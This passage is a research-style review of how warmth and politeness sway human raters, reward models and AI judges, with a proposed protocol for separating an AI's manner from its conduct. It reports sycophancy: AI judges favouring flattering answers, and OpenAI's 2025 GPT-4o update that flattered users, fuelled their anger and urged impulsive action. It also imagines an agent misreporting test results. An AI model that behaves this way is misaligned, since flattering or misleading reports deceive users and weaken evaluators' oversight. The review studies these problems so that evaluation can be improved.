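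Some annotators found pleasantries wordy, and one disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", but others liked friendly, personable answers. When the researchers trained a model to sound less human, annotators preferred its answers in 40% of cases and the original model's in 36%. This difference is not clear enough to conclude that human-like language loses a model many votes.

### A near-zero correlation

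In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) looked for simpler signs of manner in HH-RLHF, a large dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They found that whether people chose an answer had a correlation of 0.017 with its sentiment and −0.007 with its politeness markers. On average, the chosen answers were about 0.03 standard deviations more positive than the rejected ones, a difference too small for a rater to notice.

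This may be weaker evidence that tone doesn't matter than it looks, because the method could have hidden an effect. Oprea and Bâra's printed sample shows whole conversations, not just final answers, and the texts they measured averaged about 950 characters. If they scored whole conversations, most of the text was identical in the chosen and rejected versions, which would push any correlation towards zero.

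Counting markers also gives every "please" the same weight, whatever the context. If politeness wins votes in conversations about grief and loses them in those about code, its average effect can be close to zero even though it matters in both. Oprea and Bâra conclude that weak features can still help predict choices when combined.

### When voters reward agreement

Voters may also reward validation, which has more to do with a model's conduct than politeness does. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether people choose the more validating answer, and whether they still do when the user is wrong.

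The researchers, most of them at Meta, sampled conversations from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries compare four answers at a time. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid, then scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. In 93% of cases in a test set, the grader matched expert judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

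People preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one. As a share of all comparisons, the gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally validating in 70% of comparisons, so raters had fewer chances to reward validation. These ties don't explain the whole difference, because when the answers did differ, people chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena but only 52% in Community Alignment.

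The gap also depended on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF fairly well, where the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, but not Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for people who were wrong about morals or relationships. Some of these categories may contain little more than a hundred comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points.

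Findeis and colleagues found the same contrast by a different method. Among the few pairs in which one answer agreed more with a factually mistaken user, that answer won nearly two-thirds of the time on Arena, slightly less than half the time in PRISM and about a third of the time in MultiPref. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that Arena's voters reward undue agreement more than other raters do.

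One possible reason is that Arena's voters are judging answers to their own questions. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister may enjoy hearing that the sister was unreasonable. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked only to imagine that the requests were theirs, and Community Alignment's annotators knew they were taking part in a study of values. In experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side in a real conflict. But the datasets also differ in topics, raters' nationalities and the models that wrote the answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a personal stake.

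If the explanation is right, a developer who wants to know whether people prefer validation has to decide whom to ask and in what role. Independent raters would judge a quarrel better than the user would, but they would be less able to tell whether the answer met the user's needs.

If most users in a dataset are right, their votes for agreement are sensible, but a reward model trained on those votes may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

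### What reward models and automated judges learn

Reward models and automated judges can exaggerate a preference that people barely show. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less of it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other kept any side effects of rewriting out of the comparison.

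To study flattery, the team used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The flattering answers validated the user's view and mirrored their language. To study vagueness, the team used 100 questions about research on language processing. The vague answers touched on many aspects of the subject without explaining any of them. Three people judged each pair of answers. For the technical questions, the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was testing.

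People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so they had no overall preference. Three AI models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it between 75% and 85% of the time. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100 pairs. It can't be attributed to manner alone, because the flattering answers also agreed more with the user. Still, a developer that used these judges in place of people would have favoured flattery that people didn't prefer.

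The four reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, which goes against the idea that training on human choices always amplifies flattery. But they still disagreed with the human majority on 41% of the pairs. They did worse with vague answers, preferring them about 61% of the time and disagreeing with people on more than half the pairs, which is no better than chance.

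Vagueness isn't a social cue, but it can add to the effect of one. A warm, general answer contains few claims that anyone could check, and a judge that rewards both warmth and generality would prefer it to a plain answer that gives a specific dose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model learns whatever helps it predict people's choices, and it can learn to detect technical terms much more easily than good explanations. In the experiment, the five features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

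The team then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness but rose from 41% to 44% for flattery, a change that could easily be due to chance. The reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, so training against flattery moved them further from human preferences. Whether that made them worse depends on whether the aim is to copy people's choices or to reward honest answers.

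Automated judges also exaggerate some human preferences. In MultiPref, where people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, Findeis and colleagues found that the AI judge favoured length and formal language more strongly than people did, and that experts favoured them least. The researchers suggest that the AI judge may use simpler rules than human raters, and non-experts simpler rules than experts.

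The instructions given to a judge can also encourage sycophancy. Developers often ask for qualities such as empathy or supportiveness, which a judge can interpret as reasons not to contradict anyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judging instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often.

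That effect is modest, given that the values were chosen to cause problems. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. So a word like "supportive" in a judge's instructions won't by itself make a model sycophantic, although larger models and longer training could give different results.

### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

The most public failure of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model failed in conduct as well as manner. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

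OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

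The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also incorporated newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change.

Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence. Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It had also given the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new one. Finally, experienced staff had talked to it, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off.

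None of the testers explicitly identified sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, which may have made their objection sound like a matter of taste. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the model because of these impressions when test results and user feedback supported releasing it. It released the model and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, within three days of the full release, users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. An earlier limited trial had not revealed the problem, and people had liked the model.

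The testers' unease shows that paying attention to a model's manner can sometimes improve a judgment. They knew how the model normally sounded, so a change in its tone was a reason to look for a change in its conduct. The users' approval was less informative, because people may give a thumbs-up to an answer that flattered them as well as to one that helped.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user data look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The long-term measure should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it may not help with advice that they never discover was wrong. Someone can be satisfied for months with a model that keeps telling them they were right.

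## Evaluation designs that separate manner from conduct

OpenAI's testers noticed that the updated GPT-4o sounded different, but they had not measured whether it also behaved worse. Evaluators can measure this by controlling what raters read, choosing raters who took no part in the conversation, or recording what raters do as well as what they say. Each design removes some biases and leaves others, and several can accidentally remove evidence of misconduct.

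### Crossing manner with known conduct

To measure how much manner sways raters, researchers need answers whose conduct they already know. They can write a safe and a dangerous reply to the patient on warfarin, each in a warm and a plain version, and show each rater one of the four. Each manner then appears equally often with each kind of conduct, so any difference in ratings between the warm and plain versions must come from manner, provided nothing else changed.

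That proviso is hard to meet. Researchers usually have an AI model do the content-matched rewriting, which means changing the manner while keeping the claims and advice, and the model tends to change more than they asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make these begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. A reward model scored one review at −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, a difference that could be wrongly attributed to the first letter alone.

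Their remedy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues later used to study flattery, is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, still without typos, and the reward model again scored it at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is right. Applied to a warm answer *y*, the method estimates the effect of warmth as

$$R(y_{\text{plain, then warm}}) - R(y_{\text{plain}})$$

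where *R* is the score, $y_{\text{plain}}$ is the answer after a plain rewrite, and $y_{\text{plain, then warm}}$ is that version after a second, warm rewrite. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

In research on people, the best precedent for varying manner and conduct independently is Cheng and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy and style, but its four versions of the replies weren't rewritten equally. GPT-4o's original replies served as the machine-like ones that cleared the user. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite those to blame the user, then rewrote both versions in a friendly style. The original replies were therefore not rewritten, two versions were rewritten once, and the friendly replies that blamed the user were rewritten twice. Side effects of rewriting could account for part of the apparent effects of verdict and tone. The preprint *Training language models to be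 warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a better design on this point. The researchers made the cold training replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so both sets had been rewritten.

Double rewriting rests on two assumptions that warmth could easily break. The first is that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. This fails if the rewriter drops a warning when it makes an answer warmer but keeps it when it makes an answer plainer. The second is that a side effect changes the score by the same amount whether the answer is warm or plain. If warmth makes raters less sensitive to conduct, an accidental change in conduct will affect the score less in the warm version, and the errors won't cancel. The method suits side effects such as typos and length, but a person must still check that the rewrite keeps the dose and the warning.

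The warmth researchers checked 50 warm and 50 cold rewrites by hand. Even if a check of 50 finds no errors, up to about 6% of the remaining rewrites could contain one. That error rate may be tolerable in training data, but researchers running an experiment with a hundred transcripts can check every one.

Reber and colleagues also point out that removing a feature from answers that have it may not have the exact opposite effect of adding it to answers that lack it. A developer who suspects that a warm model gets undeserved credit needs to know the effect of removing warmth, while one deciding whether to make a blunt model friendlier needs to know the effect of adding it.

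Pairing each manner with each kind of conduct gives the clearest evidence about raters, but it can't be used to rank models, because the researchers decide the conduct in each answer in advance.

### Rewriting every answer into one manner

To rank models, evaluators could use a rewriter to give every answer the same neutral manner, then ask people to rate the results. Models would then no longer gain votes for a more charming manner. Evaluators wouldn't need to know in advance which answers are bad, and their main work would be checking the rewrites. Aharoni and colleagues did a limited version of this when they deleted phrases such as "in my opinion" from the moral arguments they compared, but rewriting every answer on an alignment leaderboard is still a proposal.

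The obvious source of instructions for the rewriter is *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), which lists 28 kinds of edit for making AI text less human-like. The list draws on a review of 20 papers and a study in which 350 Americans each rewrote four short AI answers. Fifteen of the 28 kinds came only from the participants. About 80% of the answers seemed human-like in some way to at least one participant.

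An evaluator can't apply the whole list, because the edits were meant to make text less human-like, not to preserve its content. Suppose a model replies, "I'm so sorry about your knee! I'm not certain, but ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. You should ask your pharmacist first." The table shows how some of the edits would change this reply.

| Edit from the inventory | Result | Does conduct change? |
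|---|---|---|
| Remove empathy | Loses "I'm so sorry about your knee!" | No |
| Remove self-reference | "I'm not certain" may become "It is not certain" | Somewhat, since the model's own doubt becomes a claim about medicine |
| Remove uncertainty | Loses "I'm not certain, but" | Yes, it now sounds surer than the model was |
| Remove unprompted information | Loses the bleeding risk, if the patient asked only about a dose | Yes, the warning has gone |
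| Remove advice | Loses the pharmacist | Yes |
| Improve correctness | Would repair a wrong dose | Yes, it hides the error |

The last edit is on the list because some participants thought that making mistakes was human. Others removed claims to human experience, such as having been a teenager from 2008 to 2012. Removing these claims makes a model seem less like a person, but it also deletes a lie that an evaluator of honesty would want raters to see. The participant who edited this example replaced "teenager" with "AI", but the new claim was also false.

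Participants made some conflicting edits, removing expressions of uncertainty from factual statements but adding them to opinions, because both changes made the text seem more objective. Of the 11 papers that proposed such edits, only five tested whether they made text seem less human. A cautious rewriter would change only greetings, thanks, compliments, sympathy, exclamation marks and offers of further help, and leave every claim, hedge, warning and recommendation as it was.

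Instructing each model to answer plainly would take less work than rewriting its answers, but the instruction could change what the models do. An instruction to be warmer made Qwen-32b less accurate, and an instruction to be terse might make another model leave out warnings. These effects can also differ between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions to help users verify answers, which raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged.

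Neutral text is also a manner that raters respond to. It can seem objective, which may make a bad answer more convincing, or cold, which may count against a good one. The choice of manner could even decide the ranking. In Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, agreeing with the user increased moral trust only in the machine-like style. If that result is right, rewriting every answer in a machine-like manner would bring back the advantage of sycophantic answers. Evaluators could guard against this by writing all the answers in each of two manners, having a separate group rate each set, and treating a ranking as settled only if it is the same in both.

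### Raters who never spoke to the model

People who have just used a helpful chatbot may rate it favourably out of gratitude, or because it told them that a quarrel was someone else's fault. Outsiders who read the transcript afterwards don't have these reasons to favour it. They should rate the transcript on a separate website that doesn't belong to the model's developer, in case they assume that the model will receive their answers. Warm prose can still sway them, because they read the same words as the user.

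Researchers already collect ratings this way. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), participants rated their own conversations, then three outsiders rated a sample of them on the same questions. *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, replaced participants who had dropped out with other people, who rated recordings of the dropouts' conversations. After adjustment for translation quality and other differences, the 380 substitute ratings were on average almost identical to the 1,358 first-hand ones. This is reassuring for ratings of a translation's usability, but it is little evidence that outsiders and participants would give similar ratings to advice that flatters the person who receives it.

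Coaching is a closer comparison. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, had 31 people discuss a problem such as poor sleep with five AI coaches. Each person rated the coaches on 19 questions. Three professional coaches and an automated judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rated all 155 transcripts on the same questions. The table shows how well the professionals' and Gemini's ratings agreed with the users', where 1 is perfect agreement.

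| Questions about | Experts and users | Automated judge and users |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Bond between coach and user | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Encouraging the user to change | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Setting specific goals | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The gap between experts and users doesn't measure social bias alone, because the experts differed from the users in training as well as in distance from the conversation, and the users knew more on some questions. Only the user can tell whether a coach understood their goal, and doing what the user intends is part of alignment. Outsiders are therefore better at judging honesty and harm than whether the user got what they wanted. An evaluator could divide the questions on that basis and ask both groups those on which disagreement would be informative.

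A motivating manner wasn't enough to win over the users in this study either. The researchers instructed one coach to be motivating and to explore people's reasons for wanting to change, but it kept asking questions and was slow to recommend anything. Users ranked it first or second only 3% of the time. However, anyone who wanted advice could easily notice this failing, while a wrong dose would not be obvious to them.

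### Planting transcripts with known conduct

Crowdsourcing companies often hide questions with known answers among real ones to catch careless workers. The proposal here is to catch raters who judge by manner in the same way, by planting warm transcripts in which the model misbehaves and blunt ones in which it behaves well. A rater who relies on manner will get most of them wrong. Each planted transcript takes as much time to rate as a real one and has to look just as natural.

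The planted set also needs warm transcripts with good conduct and blunt ones with bad conduct. Without them, a rater who approves of everything would judge every blunt transcript correctly and every warm one incorrectly, and would seem partly swayed by manner despite ignoring it. Raters who see only warm liars and blunt truth-tellers will also learn to distrust warmth, which replaces one bias with another.

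Correcting an individual rater's scores requires more planted transcripts than most projects could include. If a rater misses the misconduct in four of ten bad transcripts with a warm manner and one of ten with a blunt manner, the gap is 30 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 36. With 40 transcripts of each kind, the margin would still be 18 points. Planted transcripts are more practical for estimating a panel's average bias, or for excluding the few raters who are almost completely swayed by manner.

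### Choices that cost the rater something

People risk nothing by giving a rating, and it is often unclear what the rating means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asked people whether a chatbot's "main priority" was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Someone who answers yes might believe the chatbot has good intentions or only have found it pleasant. What people do with its advice is easier to interpret.

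In one proposed version, raters earn $1 for each question they get right with a chatbot's help, and they can pay 20 cents for a check that always reveals the truth. If a rater thinks the chatbot is wrong with probability *p*, relying on it earns 1 − *p* dollars on average, while checking earns 80 cents, so checking is the better choice when *p* is above 0.2. A rater who buys the check for a plain answer but not for a warm version of the same answer shows that they think the warm version is less likely to be wrong. Varying the price of the check would give a rough estimate of the difference.

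In simpler versions, Yazan and colleagues recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers, and Colombatto and colleagues recorded whether people followed its advice. Measuring these choices removes the effect of politeness, because people don't accept a worse answer just to be polite to a chatbot. Recording choices is slower and more expensive than collecting ratings, and choices vary so much between people that a study needs either many participants or several decisions from each.

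Relying on a model shows confidence in its ability more than in its honesty. A test of moral trust would have to give the model a reason to mislead. For example, researchers could tell raters that a shop runs the chatbot. Raters would then decide whether to let it choose a product for them, with their own bonus at stake, or to choose one themselves from a plain list. If a warm manner made people delegate more often to a chatbot with this conflict of interest, that would be better evidence of misplaced moral trust than a rating of its integrity.

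### Adjusting for manner afterwards

Leaderboards can't rerun millions of old votes, so they adjust the results statistically. Since 2024, Arena has used style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. It is easy to apply and removes the average advantage that answers gain from whichever features the analyst measures. Li and colleagues, who introduced it there, warn that their analysis is observational. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce answers that are both longer and better, and the adjustment can't separate how much each contributed to its success. The researchers hoped to run randomised trials in future.

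An adjustment can also remove real evidence. Suppose voters value a model that admits when it doesn't know, and the analyst treats "I'm not sure" as a feature of style. The adjustment will then take away credit the model earned by being honest. The same could happen with tone if the models that refuse dangerous requests sound less cheerful when they do so. Before adjusting for a feature, an analyst should ask whether a rater who cared only about conduct would have any reason to notice it.

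Another mistake is to adjust for how human the model seemed to raters. Suppose warmth makes a model seem one point more human, and each point of humanness adds 0.4 points to its honesty rating. Warmth then raises the honesty rating by 0.4 points. Comparing only raters who found the model equally human removes the route by which warmth raised the rating, so an analyst who does this will estimate an effect of zero and may conclude that warmth is harmless. The analyst can use perceived humanness to help explain the effect after estimating its full size.

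Ratings of warmth cause similar trouble because they depend partly on substance. When Kadambi and colleagues raised their chatbot's competence from minimal to medium, people rated it 1.1 points higher on warmth and 0.6 points higher on affective empathy, although the instructions about warmth were the same. Adjusting for perceived warmth would therefore remove part of the effect of competence. It is safer to adjust for the manner the researchers assigned, or for features of the text measured by someone other than the raters.

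### Telling raters the source, warning them or training them

The simplest remedy is to remind people that a machine wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest.

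The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label removed at most about a sixth of the message's influence. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Disbelief in the label can't explain these results, because 95% of the people who saw the AI label accepted it.

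When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who didn't believe the label they were shown, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance. That analysis is less reliable because it dropped 57 people from one group and 29 from the other, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label. Older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more impressive than "written by AI" would have been.

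Labels have had larger effects in other settings. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they lowered people's belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A label matters more there because learning that a photograph is artificial removes most of the reason to think the event happened, whereas labeling an argument about college sport doesn't change how good the argument is. Labels can also lower belief when they shouldn't. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt headlines with that label even when they are true or when a person wrote them. Raters who respond this way become more suspicious without getting better at telling good answers from bad.

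Disclosure can also increase trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, concludes that openness about a summary's origin affected readers' trust more than whether AI had been involved. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest or knew its limits, so a disclaimer can become another social cue. Participants said the disclaimer's wording influenced them about as much as disclaimers on financial and medical information did, but this is weak evidence because people who had seen no AI disclaimer reported nearly the same influence.

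In any case, a source label has little to offer an alignment leaderboard. Its voters already know that both answers come from machines.

A warning about a specific fault can affect raters' judgments more than a general disclosure that they are using AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three banners above a chat with a sycophantic AI system, in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. A banner that only disclosed the use of AI changed none of their perceptions of the system. One that warned of sycophancy lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, and one that also described the harm had about the same effect. None did much to reduce the influence of the system's advice. An evaluator needs accurate ratings more than users who resist the advice, so the fall in moral trust is a small success. But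 the system was sycophantic in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether warned raters would still trust an honest one.

Training could go further than a warning. Vishwarupe and colleagues' audit of benchmarks is a good model, though it judged documents rather than conversations. They wrote definitions for every score, fixed them before the coding began, and practised on two benchmarks. Two outside coders then worked independently and had to support each score above zero with a quotation and page number. They gave the same score 92% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that manner has no influence, because the same sentence can charm two people. Requiring quotations is the most promising part for judging chatbots. Raters who have to point to the sentence that misled the user must look at what the model did, and if they can't find one, they may realise that their verdict rests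 on tone.

### Correcting automated judges

Researchers can test an automated judge more thoroughly than a person, because a judge that starts afresh each time can score the warm and plain versions of an answer without remembering the first. The average difference between the two scores is the judge's bias towards warmth on those answers. Evaluators could subtract that bias from warm models' scores, or have the judge score every answer in both manners and take the average. Scoring both versions takes at least twice as much computing and corrects only for leniency. If the judge misses errors in warm text, averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

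Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, correct a judge without any rewriting. They start from a small set of human-verified comparisons. A reward model converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists gives a direction that represents how the preferred answer differs from the other. The method matches the judge's unverified verdicts to the verified ones by direction, leaving some unmatched. A verdict that matches poorly is probably a mistake, so the method reverses it. The judge needs no retraining, and the paper reports better agreement with human preferences and less sensitivity to presentation.

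The method mainly corrects a bias towards long answers, and three features make it a poor fit for tone. It treats human verdicts as correct, so if the people who verified the examples liked cheerful answers, the correction will preserve that preference. Its numbers come from a reward model, which has learned from human choices and may share their biases. It also leaves out ties, although a tie is the right verdict on two answers that differ only in manner. To correct for tone, the method would need verified examples from raters who judged conduct under one of the designs above, with ties kept in.

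### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below combines several of these designs to test whether a warm manner makes raters more lenient towards misconduct or less able to notice it. The numbers of scenarios and transcripts are suggestions.

**Materials.** The researchers write 24 scenarios in which they can establish what good conduct is. In one, a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and in another, an agent reports on software tests whose log is available. Each scenario has a good answer and a bad one, similar in length and confidence. An AI model rewrites every answer twice, first warmly and then plainly in half of the scenarios, and in the reverse order in the other half. The researchers use only the rewrites, which gives them 96 transcripts. Two checkers who don't know the purpose of the study list the claims, hedges, warnings and advice in each transcript, and the researchers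 replace any scenario in which the warm and plain versions differ in any of these. A separate group confirms that the warm versions sound warmer.

Half of the raters, chosen at random, read only warm transcripts, and the other half read only plain ones. Each rater reads one transcript from every scenario, 12 with good conduct and 12 with bad, in random order. Because no rater sees two versions of the same scenario, the study's purpose is hard to guess. None of the raters has talked to the model.

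After each transcript, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: did the model mislead the user, did it put anyone at risk, and did it fail to do what the user intended? Any yes counts as a flag, and the rater must mark the sentence responsible. Raters then score the model's honesty and ability from 0 to 10. They rate how much they like the model on a separate page, so that liking is less likely to affect their other answers. Raters earn a bonus for correct verdicts. After recording a verdict, they can spend part of the bonus on a fact-check and revise the verdict.

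Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate each rater's sensitivity and threshold from the rater's hit rate on bad transcripts and false-alarm rate on good ones. A rater who flags all 12 bad transcripts would have an infinite sensitivity, so the usual fix is to add half a flag to each count and one transcript to each total. Researchers should report the differences in sensitivity and threshold between the warm and plain groups, with 95% intervals, along with the raw percentages. They should also report the effects of manner and conduct on the honesty ratings. Dividing the effect of manner by the effect of conduct shows how much good conduct a warm manner can replace. The rate of paid checks shows whether raters act on their impressions.

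**Sample size.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That is 393 per group for a difference of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, and 64 per group for a medium difference of 0.5, after a slight correction for small samples. Since many of the effects on trust in earlier experiments were below 0.2, the smaller study would probably miss what it was looking for.

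Having each rater judge both good and bad conduct greatly reduces the number of raters needed. If four separate groups each saw one combination, researchers would have to detect blindness by comparing two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between those differences takes about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in all. In the proposed design, every rater has a sensitivity score, and two groups of 393 are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in those scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, which is a guess, that difference is equivalent to raters catching 65% of the bad answers instead of 70%, with no change in false alarms.

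Cheng and colleagues' experiment on style had 804 participants and aimed to detect differences of 0.1. By this formula, two groups of about 400 have only a 29% chance of detecting a difference that small. (They may have meant *f*, a related measure on which 0.1 equals a *d* of 0.2.) The same sample could reliably detect an interaction between style and verdict only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment also used four scenarios, and adding raters can't make up for having so few. The analysis should treat the 24 scenarios as a sample from many possible ones, which will widen the intervals if warmth matters in some and not in others.

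Hiring 786 raters for 36 minutes each would cost about $5,700 before fees and bonuses, at the $12 an hour that Cheng and colleagues paid.

**Reading the results.** The table compares the warm group with the plain one.

| Finding | Flags on bad answers | Flags on good answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Fewer | Fewer | About the same |
| Blindness | Fewer | The same or more | Lower |
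| Suspicion of warmth | More | More | About the same |
| No meaningful effect | About the same | About the same | About the same |

Leniency and blindness can occur together, raising the threshold and lowering sensitivity. Warmth could also make people suspicious, since in earlier experiments it sometimes made chatbots less persuasive or seem less authentic.

The researchers should decide beforehand what range of effects is small enough to ignore, and claim "no meaningful effect" only if the whole 95% interval falls inside that range for both sensitivity and threshold. A statistically nonsignificant result alone isn't enough to establish the last row. If the limit is 0.2 standard deviations and the true effect on a measure is zero, the interval for that measure would fall inside the range about 60% of the time with groups of 393 and about 80% of the time with groups of 525.

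Raters who see only one manner might also react less to it than voters who see two answers side by side. To test this, each rater could compare a few pairs of answers after the main task, with identical conduct but different manners and a tie allowed. If people choose the warm answer more often than the plain one but showed no leniency toward warm answers in the main task, the side-by-side format would be the most likely cause. A leaderboard could then reduce the bias by collecting separate ratings of each answer.
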